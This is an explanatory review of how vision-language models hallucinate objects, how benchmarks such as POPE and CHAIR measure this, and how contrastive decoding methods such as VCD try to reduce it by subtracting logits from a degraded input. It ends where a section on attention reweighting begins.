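# Inference-time interventions that make vision-language models rely on the image

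## How vision-language models come to describe what is not in the picture, and how this is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, so it can caption a photograph or answer questions about it. A characteristic mistake of these models is object hallucination, which means naming an object that the image does not contain, or affirming that it is there when asked. One remedy is to retrain the model. Another is to leave the trained model unchanged and intervene at inference time, while it generates text. These interventions fall into three families: contrastive decoding, which compares the model's output with its output on a degraded input; attention reweighting, which increases the weight the model gives to the image; and activation steering, which pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction. All three aim for grounding, meaning that the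 answer depends on the relevant content of the image and changes correctly when that content changes.

This mistake is older than the current models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested earlier captioning systems and found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions mentioned something that was not in the image. Adding a large language model did not solve the problem. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, for short captions, and 32.7% of them contained an absent object. They cite a figure of 13.0% for OSCAR, a much smaller system of the previous generation.

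### From picture to next word

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA. LLaVA and its successor, LLaVA-1.5, have a simple design and are used in much of the research on hallucination, so we will follow one photograph through LLaVA-1.5.

The photograph first goes to a separately trained vision encoder called CLIP. CLIP takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) per patch, for a total of 576 (*Imp*, 2024). A small connector network then converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for words. The original LLaVA did this with a single matrix; *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced it with a two-layer network and got better results. The converted vectors are called image tokens. The language model processes them as 576 more entries in its input sequence,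 alongside the tokens of the user's question.

The language model is Vicuna, which in the 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In every layer each position in the sequence has a vector of its own, the hidden state. A layer updates the hidden state at position *i* partly through attention: it computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how relevant each position *j* up to and including *i* is, and turns the scores into weights,

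$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}.$$

It then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The weights of one head at one position sum to one, so giving more weight to image tokens means giving less to text tokens.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a logit $z_w$ for every token *w* in its vocabulary. The same exponential formula turns logits into probabilities:

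$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}.$$

The decoder picks a token and appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again for the next one. Contrastive decoding changes the logits, attention reweighting changes the attention weights $a_{ij}$ (or the scores they are computed from), and activation steering changes the hidden states.

The image enters this process only once, at the input. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that this is true of the common designs, including models such as InstructBLIP that compress the encoder's output into a small, fixed number of vectors. A network trained mostly on text does all the later processing.

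### The language prior

Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a captioning system that described a photograph of food as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although the photograph showed no fork. They had also trained two simpler models for comparison. One saw only the image, and its top guesses were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The other saw only the preceding words of the caption, and its first guess for the last word was the same mistaken word, "fork", followed by "spoon" and "bowl".

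This expectation, called the language prior, is what the model would predict from the text so far and from which objects usually occur together, regardless of what this image shows. The model could not write a sentence without this prior, but it causes errors when the pictured scene differs from the usual one.

Rohrbach and colleagues scored how well each system's errors agreed with the image-only model and with the text-only model. The systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors that agreed with the text-only model. The researchers also used a test set whose object pairs had never appeared together in training. For one attention-based captioner, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, as one would expect if the system relied on familiar combinations.

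Li and colleagues found the same pattern in four newer models, using MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. In photographs that contained a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the objects the models invented, depending on the model, were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table in the dataset. If the invented objects had been spread evenly over the 80 kinds, those ten would have made up about an eighth.

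### Missed, unused or overridden

An invented fork can have at least three explanations, and they call for different repairs.

- The encoder missed it. The 576 vectors do not settle whether there is a fork on the table, perhaps because the cutlery is tiny or blurred.
- The language model did not use what the encoder supplied. The information is in the image tokens, but it has no effect on the choice of the word.
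- The prior overrode it. The visual information does lower the logit of "fork", and the expectation from the text raises it by more.

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes, for text, between facts that are unavailable and reliable passages that the model has but ignores. Only new evidence helps in the first case, and the methods covered here add none. They run the same weights on the same photograph and change how the model uses the result, so they mainly address information that is unused or overridden. If the encoder did not capture the fork, these methods have little to amplify.

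Bendre and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states whether an object was present in an image. They used questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" that the model had answered "yes", rightly or wrongly. The probe could detect whether the object was present from layer 8 onwards, and the mistaken "yes" formed by layer 12. So the image encoder is not the cause of at least some of these errors. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples, so its success shows that the information is in the hidden states, but not that the language model could use it to answer.

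It is harder to tell whether a model failed to use a cue or overrode it, because its answer looks the same in both cases. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, tried to separate the two using models' written reasoning. They edited photographs to give familiar things odd properties, such as a squirrel with spiky quills instead of soft grey fur, and sorted the wrong answers by the error in the reasoning. In 49.8% of them, the model asserted the usual property without sufficiently inspecting the picture. In another 33.3%, it found the object but still gave it the usual property. In 13.2%, it first described the odd property correctly and then reasoned its way back to the usual one, which is a clear case of an overriding prior. These percentages are suggestive at best, because a language model assigned the labels and a written chain of reasoning need not match the computation that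 produced the answer.

### How the choice of token creates errors of its own

Once the model has computed probabilities for the next token, a decoding method uses them to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while direct sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) shows that the choice between greedy decoding and direct sampling can change a model's error rate. When asked whether a picture without a cell phone contained one, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable answer, so it would make no errors on a thousand questions like this one. Direct sampling picks each answer as often as its probability implies, so it would make about 88 errors with the same model and images.

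Those 88 errors are unrelated to the model's use of the picture, and any method that cuts off improbable tokens will remove them. Contrastive decoding includes such a method, called the plausibility constraint. A new method can therefore show a large improvement over direct sampling that greedy decoding alone would have achieved, so readers always have to check which baseline a paper used.

### POPE: asking about one object at a time

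Li and colleagues proposed the benchmark that most often serves to test these methods. POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, asks yes-or-no questions about named objects. For each of 500 images there are six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so the correct answers split evenly. The benchmark comes in three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

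- Random: any object that is not in the image.
- Popular: the objects most frequent in the whole dataset, provided that this image lacks them.
- Adversarial: the objects that most often accompany what the image does show, such as a fork for a laid table without one.

*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) notes that the adversarial version tests the language prior most directly. It is also the hardest version. In the original experiments, InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on random questions to 81.4% on popular and 74.4% on adversarial ones. Later papers use all three versions on three image collections, MS COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, for 27,000 questions in total, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

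A POPE score means little without the share of "yes" answers. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions, and its accuracy was 50.8%, about chance. Li and colleagues' main metric was F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that get a "yes". LLaVA's F1 was 67.0, only slightly above the 66.7 that a program would score by answering "yes" to every question.

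The "yes" share also shows which kind of error a model makes. Yin and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding gets 87.1% of the random MS COCO questions right and answers "yes" to 39.2%. Because half of the objects are present, these two numbers imply that the model denies about 24% of the objects that are there and affirms only about 2% of those that are not. Nearly all of its errors on this version are omissions, so a method could raise the score a good deal just by making "yes" more likely, without preventing any hallucinations. On the adversarial GQA questions, the model gets 80.9% right and answers "yes" to 54.0%. By the same arithmetic, it affirms about 23% of absent objects, and making "yes" more likely would add to these errors.

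POPE also misses wrong colours, counts and positions, because its questions cover only whether an object exists. Each question names the object, whereas a model writing a caption has to come up with the names itself. Li and colleagues still found good agreement between POPE answers and captions for two models, which they picked because the models' answers were fairly balanced. Of the 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP denied in POPE, none appeared in its captions, and of the 1,445 that MiniGPT-4 denied, five did.

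The claim that POPE is stable under rewording has weak support. LLaVA's F1 score stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings, but LLaVA answers "yes" to almost every question, so its score could hardly have changed.

### CHAIR: counting the objects in a caption

CHAIR, which stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, works on free text. Rohrbach and colleagues defined it in two forms:

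$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

A lower score is better. A program converts each word of the caption to the singular and uses a list of synonyms to match it to one of the 80 MS COCO categories, so that "player" counts as a person but "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It then compares these objects with those that annotators outlined in the photograph or mentioned in their own captions. Both sources are necessary because the outlines omit some objects that people name, such as a coffee table, which people call a "table" but the category "dining table" excludes, and people seldom mention everything in view.

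Suppose a model writes two captions. The first is "A dining table with a bowl, a cup and a fork", but the image contains no fork. The second is "A dog next to a chair", which is correct. The captions mention six objects, one of which is absent, so CHAIR-I is 1/6. One of the two captions mentions an absent object, so CHAIR-S is 1/2.

Suppose the first caption stopped early, at "A dining table with a bowl". Both CHAIR scores would drop to zero, a perfect result, but the caption would also omit the cup, which really was on the table. CHAIR does not penalise omissions, so a method can lower it by making the model say less. Some papers, including *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), therefore also report recall, the share of the objects in the photograph that the caption mentions. In the example, recall would fall from 5/5 to 4/5 if the two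 photographs contained no other objects.

CHAIR's other limitation is that it only checks for objects in 80 categories. If the first caption had invented a candle or a napkin instead of a fork, CHAIR would not have counted an error. It also doesn't detect when a caption gives the wrong colour for a cup that is in the picture.

CHAIR scores also depend on the prompt. When Li and colleagues replaced "Generate a short caption of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image", LLaVA's CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, no doubt partly because the captions got longer. CHAIR scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the prompts and length limits match, which they often don't.

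### Two broader benchmarks

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 14 subtasks that test perception and cognition with hand-written questions. All the questions are yes-or-no, according to *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026), so a general shift towards answering "yes" can change MME's scores just as it changes POPE's. LLaVA-Bench is a small set of open-ended requests, with 90 about 30 MS COCO photographs and 60 about 24 more varied pictures (*Multimodal Foundation Models*, 2023). It relies on another model to judge the answers. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes how GPT-4 rated the answers to the 90 requests from 1 to 10, so the result reflects GPT-4's preferences in style and detail as well as the answers' accuracy.

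### Hallucination in the models of 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that vision-language models still describe things that are not in the picture, despite better training since LLaVA-1.5 came out in 2023.

To build ReactBench, Zhou and colleagues took real photographs of familiar pairs of objects, erased one object from each with an image editor, and asked about the missing one. One picture shows a skateboard without wheels. UniHall, from *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), has 2,170 questions sorted by types of hallucination, including plain object existence. The table gives the share of answers that each benchmark counts as hallucinated, for open models without any intervention.

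| Model | Test | Date | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | ReactBench, erased objects | May 2026 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | ReactBench, erased objects | May 2026 | 35.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | ReactBench, erased objects | May 2026 | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | ReactBench, erased objects | May 2026 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | UniHall, object existence | August 2026 | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UniHall, object existence | August 2026 | 9.5% |
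| GLM-4.6V-Flash | UniHall, object existence | August 2026 | 20.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | UniHall, object existence | August 2026 | 23.0% |

ReactBench uses questions designed to mislead models and counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, so its figures are not the rates a user would see with ordinary pictures. One type of question offers a false choice, such as whether there are wheels or chicken wings under the skateboard, when the right answer is neither. Across models, accuracy on erased objects was poor even for direct questions, at 57.8%, and fell to 31.6% for false-choice questions. Some of the failures may therefore come from difficulty rejecting a false choice rather than from misreading the picture.

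Asking Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its accuracy on altered properties (such as the squirrel with quills) from 55.4% to 63.4%, but lowered its accuracy on erased objects from 64.5% to 58.9%.

UniHall's existence questions are closer to POPE, and the rates are correspondingly lower. The newer Qwen model does worse on them than the older one, but the gap is probably too small to mean much. Scores in this category differ by multiples of half a point, which would fit about 200 questions, and the gap would then be nine answers. Closed models are in the same range, with 14.5% for GPT-5.2 and 22.0% for Gemini-3-Pro. UniHall's overall rates are much higher, such as 32.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but they include made-up facts and failures to refuse, which more attention to the image would not fix.

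An automatic scorer produced these rates. It agreed with human annotators on about 74% of answers, so differences of a few points between models are not very reliable. Zhou and colleagues also altered the questions and images automatically, adding distracting text or cluttered backgrounds while trying to keep the task the same. These changes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall rate from 29.8% to 36.5%.

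## The case for subtracting the language prior from the output

A vision-language model will still describe a photograph that has been heavily obscured by visual noise. Because little of the image is visible, the description comes mostly from the language prior, such as the expectation that tables usually have forks on them or that bananas are usually yellow. Contrastive decoding runs the model on the clear photograph and on a degraded copy, and treats the second result as an estimate of what the model would have predicted whatever the picture showed. Subtracting the second result from the first should leave what the picture contributed.

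Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, turned this argument into a method, VCD, which most later methods in this family modify. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SECOND*, trace the subtraction to earlier work on text generation, in which researchers contrasted a strong language model with a weak one, on the view that any mistake the strong model makes is worse in the weak one. VCD needs only one model, because running it on a noisy copy of the image takes the place of the weak model.

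The argument depends on noise bringing out the language prior, rather than just making the answers worse. Leng and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise, the model's probability for "black" fell, and it began to favour "yellow" and "green". That is a single picture, but they also counted errors on MS COCO photographs. As the argument predicts, models given distorted images invented more of the objects common in the dataset, and more of those that usually appear with a dining table. They also found that LLaVA-1.5's POPE scores drop as the noise increases, but that is weaker support, since any model would do worse on a picture it cannot make out.

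### VCD, one token at a time

To produce each token, VCD goes through these steps (the first is necessary only once per image):

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image in many small steps, as in the training of image generators. Each step computes $v_t = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\,v_{t-1} + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\varepsilon_t$, where $v_0$ is the original image and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. With $\gamma = 0.1$, about 35% of the original signal's strength remains after 20 steps.
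2. Run the model on both images, with the same question and the same text so far. Every candidate token $w$ now has two logits, $z_w$ from the original image and $z'_w$ from the noisy one.
3. Combine the two logits into a contrasted one, using the formula below.
4. Apply the plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose probability in the original run is less than $b$ times that of the top token.
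5. Turn the remaining logits into probabilities, choose a token, append it to the text in both runs, and return to step 2.

The formula in step 3 is

$$z^{\text{VCD}}_w = (1+a)\,z_w - a\,z'_w = z_w + a\,(z_w - z'_w).$$

The usual settings are $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, and with $a = 0$ the formula reduces to ordinary decoding.

The right-hand form shows why the original logit has the weight $1+a$ instead of 1. If the noise makes no difference to a token, the token keeps its original logit. If the noise lowers the logit, the token depended on the picture, and it gets a bonus of $a$ times the drop. VCD therefore doesn't delete the prior, which is still part of $z_w$. It adds an extra reward for visual support. In terms of probabilities, the contrasted probability is proportional to

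$$p(w)\left(\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}\right)^{a},$$

that is, the original probability times a power of the factor by which the clear picture raised it. Leng and colleagues point out that image generators use the same formula to make a picture follow its text prompt more closely, by contrasting a run that has the prompt with one that lacks it.

Suppose a photograph shows a table with a fork but no spoon, and the model is about to name the cutlery.

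| | Fork | Spoon |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, original image | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Logit, noisy image | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Contrasted logit, $a = 1$ | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 2 × 2.2 − 2.0 = 2.4 |

Greedy decoding on the original image would output "spoon". The noise lowers the logit of "fork" by 1.5 but that of "spoon" by only 0.2, so "spoon" hardly depended on the picture. After the contrast, "fork" leads by 1.1. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "fork" would rise from 45% to 75%.

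### Why VCD needs the plausibility constraint

Nearly all of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary are absurd at any given point, and the subtraction can lift one of them to the top. Suppose "banjo" has a logit of −3.0 with the original image, which makes it about 0.6% as probable as "spoon", and its logit with the noisy image happens to be −10.0. Its contrasted logit is then 2 × (−3.0) + 10.0 = 4.0, which ranks it above "fork".

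Leng and colleagues also argue that the noisy run still gets grammar and common sense right, so penalising every token it gives a high probability would penalise good tokens and promote implausible ones.

The constraint keeps a token only if

$$p(w) \ge b \cdot \max_u p(u),$$

where both probabilities come from the original run. With $b = 0.1$, a token's logit has to be within 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) of the top one. In the example the cut-off is at −0.1, so "fork" stays and "banjo" goes. When the model is very sure of a token, the constraint may leave only that token, and the contrast then has no effect.

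Tong, Xia and Zhou (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding*, measured how much their contrastive method, LayerCD, depends on this rule. LayerCD answered 85.7% of the random POPE questions on MS COCO correctly with the rule and 62.2% without it. Even a very lax threshold of $b = 0.001$ restored accuracy to 82.0%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from tokens less than a thousandth as probable as the top one, probably because most such tokens aren't answers to a yes-or-no question.

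The constraint also removes errors caused only by random sampling. In the earlier cell-phone question, the wrong answer had a probability of 8.8%, just under the 9.1% cut-off set by $b = 0.1$, so the decoder could never draw it. A comparison between VCD and direct sampling therefore measures the combined effect of the constraint and the contrast.

### The original results

Leng and colleagues made that comparison in the VCD paper. They tested three models from 2023 on all three versions of POPE and all three image collections, with direct sampling as the baseline. VCD also sampled at random, but from the contrasted and filtered probabilities. The table shows percent accuracy on MS COCO without and with VCD, averaged over five runs.

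| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.3 → 87.7 | 81.9 → 85.4 | 79.0 → 80.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 84.7 → 88.6 | 84.1 → 87.1 | 82.3 → 84.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 80.7 → 84.5 | 78.2 → 81.5 | 75.8 → 79.6 |

Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 5.8 points in all 27 combinations of model, collection and version. These results made contrastive decoding popular. They are now only of historical interest, because the models are old and direct sampling is a weak baseline.

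Even taken at face value, these gains fit the argument imperfectly. Adversarial questions are about objects that usually appear with those in the picture, so removing the prior's influence should help most on these questions. For LLaVA-1.5, it helped least on them in all three collections. On MS COCO, the gain was 4.4 points on random questions but 1.9 on adversarial ones. InstructBLIP gained about as much on adversarial questions as on random ones.

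VCD also removed different kinds of error in different models. On the adversarial MS COCO questions, it made LLaVA-1.5 recognise more of the objects that were present (83% instead of 73%), but the paper's figures imply that the model also affirmed more of the absent ones (about 22% instead of 15%), which counts as more object hallucination. InstructBLIP improved as intended, with false affirmations falling from about 27% to 20% while it recognised as many present objects as before.

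VCD also raised the scores that GPT-4V gave to open-ended answers on LLaVA-Bench. The accuracy rating rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 10 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 4.8 to 6.7 for Qwen-VL. On the four MME subtasks that test existence, count, position and colour, the total rose for all three models, although the position score fell slightly for Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP.

### Other ways to degrade the input

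Noise damages the whole image, and Leng and colleagues themselves suggested that blurring individual objects might work better. Later methods keep the subtraction but change the input to the second run.

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) disturbs the instruction and leaves the image unchanged. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a role such as "You are a confused object detector" before the question. In InstructBLIP, the network that compresses the image also reads the instruction, so a misleading instruction can change which visual information reaches the language model. Prefixes meant to make the model more confident increased hallucination, and prefixes meant to confuse it increased hallucination more. ICD subtracts $\lambda$ times the logit from the disturbed instruction without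 first scaling up the original logit. For $\lambda$ below 1, this ranks the tokens exactly as VCD's formula does with $a = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$, but gives flatter probabilities.

LayerCD takes its second input from inside the vision encoder. An encoder such as CLIP processes the picture in successive layers, and the early ones mostly capture edges and colours. Tong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated far more when it received the output of an early layer, so they contrast the first layer with the last. On the random MS COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 recognised slightly more of the objects that were present, and the share of its "yes" answers that were right rose from 92.2% to 96.4%. Cambrian-8B gained far more, going from 62.5% to 75.7% accuracy, but it had a lot of room to improve because its baseline had recognised only a third of the objects that were present.

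Self-introspective decoding (SID) and a related method, AvisC, change the image tokens instead. Both select which tokens to alter based on how relevant they are or how much attention they receive.

*SECOND* varies the scale of the picture. Park and colleagues start with a version of the image that is only a quarter as wide and high as the encoder's normal input, and then repeat the process at up to three larger sizes. At each new size they add only the patches to which the model gave the most attention at the previous one. The share of patches they add is

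$$p_{\text{select}} = \frac{e^{\lambda H} - 1}{e^{\lambda} - 1},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the attention, scaled to run from 0 (all on one spot) to 1 (spread evenly), and $\lambda$ is usually 1. A model that is looking everywhere therefore gets almost the whole picture in finer detail, and one that has already settled on an object gets little more.

The logits from the four stages, $z^{(1)}$ to $z^{(4)}$, then go into a chain of contrasts:

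$$z^{(4)} + \alpha\,(z^{(4)} - z^{(3)}) + \beta\,(z^{(3)} - z^{(2)}) + \gamma\,(z^{(2)} - z^{(1)}).$$

If the three weights are equal, the middle stages cancel, leaving VCD's formula with the coarsest image as the degraded input. This simpler contrast and the full chain reached the same best F1 score on POPE, 89.2. The chain did better only on MMStar, a broader test of perception and reasoning.

Selecting patches also contributes little by itself. It gave LLaVA-NeXT an F1 score of 87.5 on MS COCO, compared with 87.1 with all patches, so the contrast accounts for most of the improvement in that model. The gains also varied across models. The half-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision dropped from 88.4% to 87.9% accuracy on the same questions.

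Object-aligned contrast tries to hide the objects themselves. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) uses DINO, a separate vision network that learned from unlabelled images and whose attention tends to focus on objects. The method fills the 80% of the picture that DINO's attention marks as most salient with the image's average colour. Masking 20% instead changed the F1 score on MS COCO by at most half a point. Perhaps the most salient fifth already contains the decisive evidence, but the result would look the same if the gain came mostly from the plausibility constraint.

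DINO doesn't take the question as input, either. If the question is about a small fork beside a large cake, the mask may hide the cake instead of the fork in the second run. *Mask What Matters* acknowledges this limitation and notes that masks can also cover too much or too little in cluttered scenes.

The most elaborate variant contrasts the photograph with different pictures. In *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee and Song, 2025), the model first drafts a caption by greedy decoding. The object detector YOLO then checks which objects in the draft are in the photograph. For each object the detector does not find, the method (RVCD) retrieves an artificial picture of only that object on a white background, runs the model on it, and contrasts the result with the original. If the draft mentioned a fork and the detector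 found none, RVCD lowers the probability of the words that a picture of a fork makes more likely.

This causes collateral damage, because the prior is at work on the artificial pictures too. Shown a lone fork, LLaVA-1.5 ranks "fork" first but also puts words such as "knife", "spoon" and "table" near the top, and any of these may really be in the photograph. RVCD therefore adds back a little of the logits from pictures of the objects that the detector did confirm:

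$$z + \alpha \sum_i (z - n_i) + \beta \sum_j (p_j - z),$$

where the $n_i$ come from pictures of unconfirmed objects and the $p_j$ from pictures of confirmed ones. The recommended weights are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

On MS COCO captions, RVCD cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 22.1% with greedy decoding to 11.3%, and CHAIR-I from 7.1% to 3.9%. BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording with human captions, fell slightly, from 16.1 to 15.5. These are the largest reductions of any method in this section, but they come from the detector. When Lee and Song skipped detection and subtracted every object in the draft, CHAIR-S rose to 29.0%, worse than with no intervention. With a perfect detector, simulated from the human annotations, it fell to 8.4%. RVCD thus differs from the other methods covered here by bringing in new visual evidence instead of making the model use what it has. Its library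 of pictures also covers exactly the words on CHAIR's list of objects, so the results provide little evidence of how well it works on other objects.

The next table compares POPE accuracy in percent. Each row has its own baseline, and the "With VCD" column gives VCD's accuracy in the same experiment.

| Method | Model and questions | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | With VCD | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
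| ICD (2024) | InstructBLIP, MS COCO adversarial | Direct sampling | 75.8 | 79.6 | 80.9 |
| LayerCD (2025) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MS COCO adversarial | Direct sampling | 79.0 | 78.3 | 82.1 |
| SECOND (2025) | LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna-7B, MS COCO popular | Unmodified model | 87.7 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| RVCD (2025) | LLaVA-1.5, MS COCO | Greedy decoding | 72.2 | 69.9 | 88.5 |
| Object-aligned contrast (2026) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial, three collections | "Regular" decoding | 77.4 | 79.4 | 81.9 |

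The baselines vary too much for the last column to be used as a ranking. Tong and colleagues also tried LayerCD with greedy decoding and reported that it raised accuracy on the random MS COCO questions from 83.2% to 85.7%. But Yin and colleagues measured 87.1% for the same model and version with greedy decoding and no intervention, so it is unclear whether LayerCD would help in Yin and colleagues' set-up.

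VCD has not replicated well. In the original paper, Leng and colleagues found that VCD raised accuracy on random questions from 83.3% to 87.7%, but when Tong and colleagues reran it, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.3%. VCD made LLaVA-1.5 recognise more of the objects present in the original tests, but fewer in the rerun (68% instead of 73%). With InstructBLIP, Wang and colleagues reported a total of 367 for VCD on the four MME subtasks, compared with 448 in the original paper. Differences in settings or code may explain these gaps, but they are larger than most of the gains reported for new variants over VCD.

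### What the degraded run has to get wrong

All these methods rely on the same condition. Write $\Delta_w = z_w - z'_w$ for the amount by which the degradation lowers a token's logit. The contrast then changes the gap between a true object $t$ and a false one $f$ by

$$a\,(\Delta_t - \Delta_f).$$

Subtraction helps only if the degradation lowers the true object's score more than the false one's. In the earlier example, the drops differed by 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, which turned the true object's deficit of 0.2 into a lead of 1.1. The second run must support the hallucinated content as strongly as the first run did while its support for the true content collapses, so making it worse in general is not enough.

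This fails in some ordinary situations. If the fork is blurry and looks like a spoon to the encoder, the image supports "spoon", noise removes that support, and the contrast favors the wrong answer. The contrast can also fail when the expected object is actually there. Suppose the model correctly scores "fork" at 2.2 and "spoon" at 2.0. With the noisy image, "fork" falls only to 2.0, because tables usually have forks, while "spoon" drops to 0.5. The contrast then gives "fork" 2.4 and "spoon" 3.5, turning a correct answer into a hallucination. This case is plausible because most objects in most photographs are where one would expect them.

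In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the condition directly. For each of 2,000 MS COCO photographs, they wrote a question with five options: one object that was present and four that were absent. The absent objects were one that often appears with something in the picture, one that fits the scene as a whole, one that does not fit it, and one chosen at random. They then recorded the logits of all five options from both runs, before any plausibility constraint, and calculated whether the contrast favoured the present object over the average absent one. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

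| Method | Questions where the contrast favoured the true object | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy, $a = 1$ | Accuracy, $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

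For VCD, the condition failed on most questions. Adding noise to the whole picture lowered the scores of the false objects more than that of the true one, and strengthening the contrast made the answers worse. This counts against the original version of the argument, but not against subtraction itself, since the other three methods use the same formula and did better than no contrast.

ICD makes small adjustments that nearly always go in the right direction, so tripling $a$ helps. SID makes much larger adjustments, which correct the most answers but also spoil ten times as many as ICD's, and a larger $a$ amplifies both effects. The second run need not favour the false object in absolute terms. On the questions that AvisC corrected, the contrast raised the true object's logit by 17.4 and its strongest rival's by 16.2, and this small difference was enough to correct the answers.

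The test covers only the first token of a multiple-choice answer, so it doesn't show what happens over a whole caption, and it uses only LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. AvisC and SID improved accuracy on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of both models. ICD did not, and it failed on InstructBLIP, whose design had motivated it. On the 13-billion version of InstructBLIP, the contrast favoured the true object on only 5.6% of the questions. That result may mean little, because the model scored 21.8% without any intervention, about what guessing would achieve with five options. But the 7-billion version started at 47.2%, and ICD lowered that to 41.7%.

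## The case for raising attention to the image

Attention reweighting intervenes earlier than contrastive decoding, while the model is still processing the image. Its proponents argue that image tokens get little attention relative to their number, that their share shrinks as the text gets longer, and that models tend to hallucinate when the image has little influence. If low attention lets the language prior take over, raising it should restore the image's influence.

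Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) built the first widely used method on this argument in *Paying More Attention to Image*. They measured where LLaVA's attention goes while it describes a photograph. The image tokens did not receive much of the attention, although the input contains 576 of them and only about two dozen other tokens. They also took captions that mentioned an object that was not in the photograph, cut each one off just before the object's name, removed the photograph and let the model continue. The model often named the same object within the next ten tokens, so in those cases the preceding text was enough to produce the error. The test would be more convincing with a comparison to correctly named objects, since the preceding text probably predicts many of those too.

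*MINT* (Wang, Yang and Zhou, 2025) found a similar imbalance when LLaVA-1.5-7B answered prompts about 500 MS COCO photographs. The model gave the most attention to the system prompt, the standard instruction that opens every conversation and is unrelated to the picture.

The best evidence on timing comes from *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2025). Attention weights in a single layer don't reliably show how much each token influences the output, because each layer mixes information from many tokens. Fazli and colleagues therefore traced each input token's contribution through all the layers. They had InstructBLIP describe pictures in detail and calculated what share of the influence on each object word came from the image. The share was lower for hallucinated objects than for real ones, and it fell as the description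 got longer. Hallucinated words also came later in the text and had lower probabilities.

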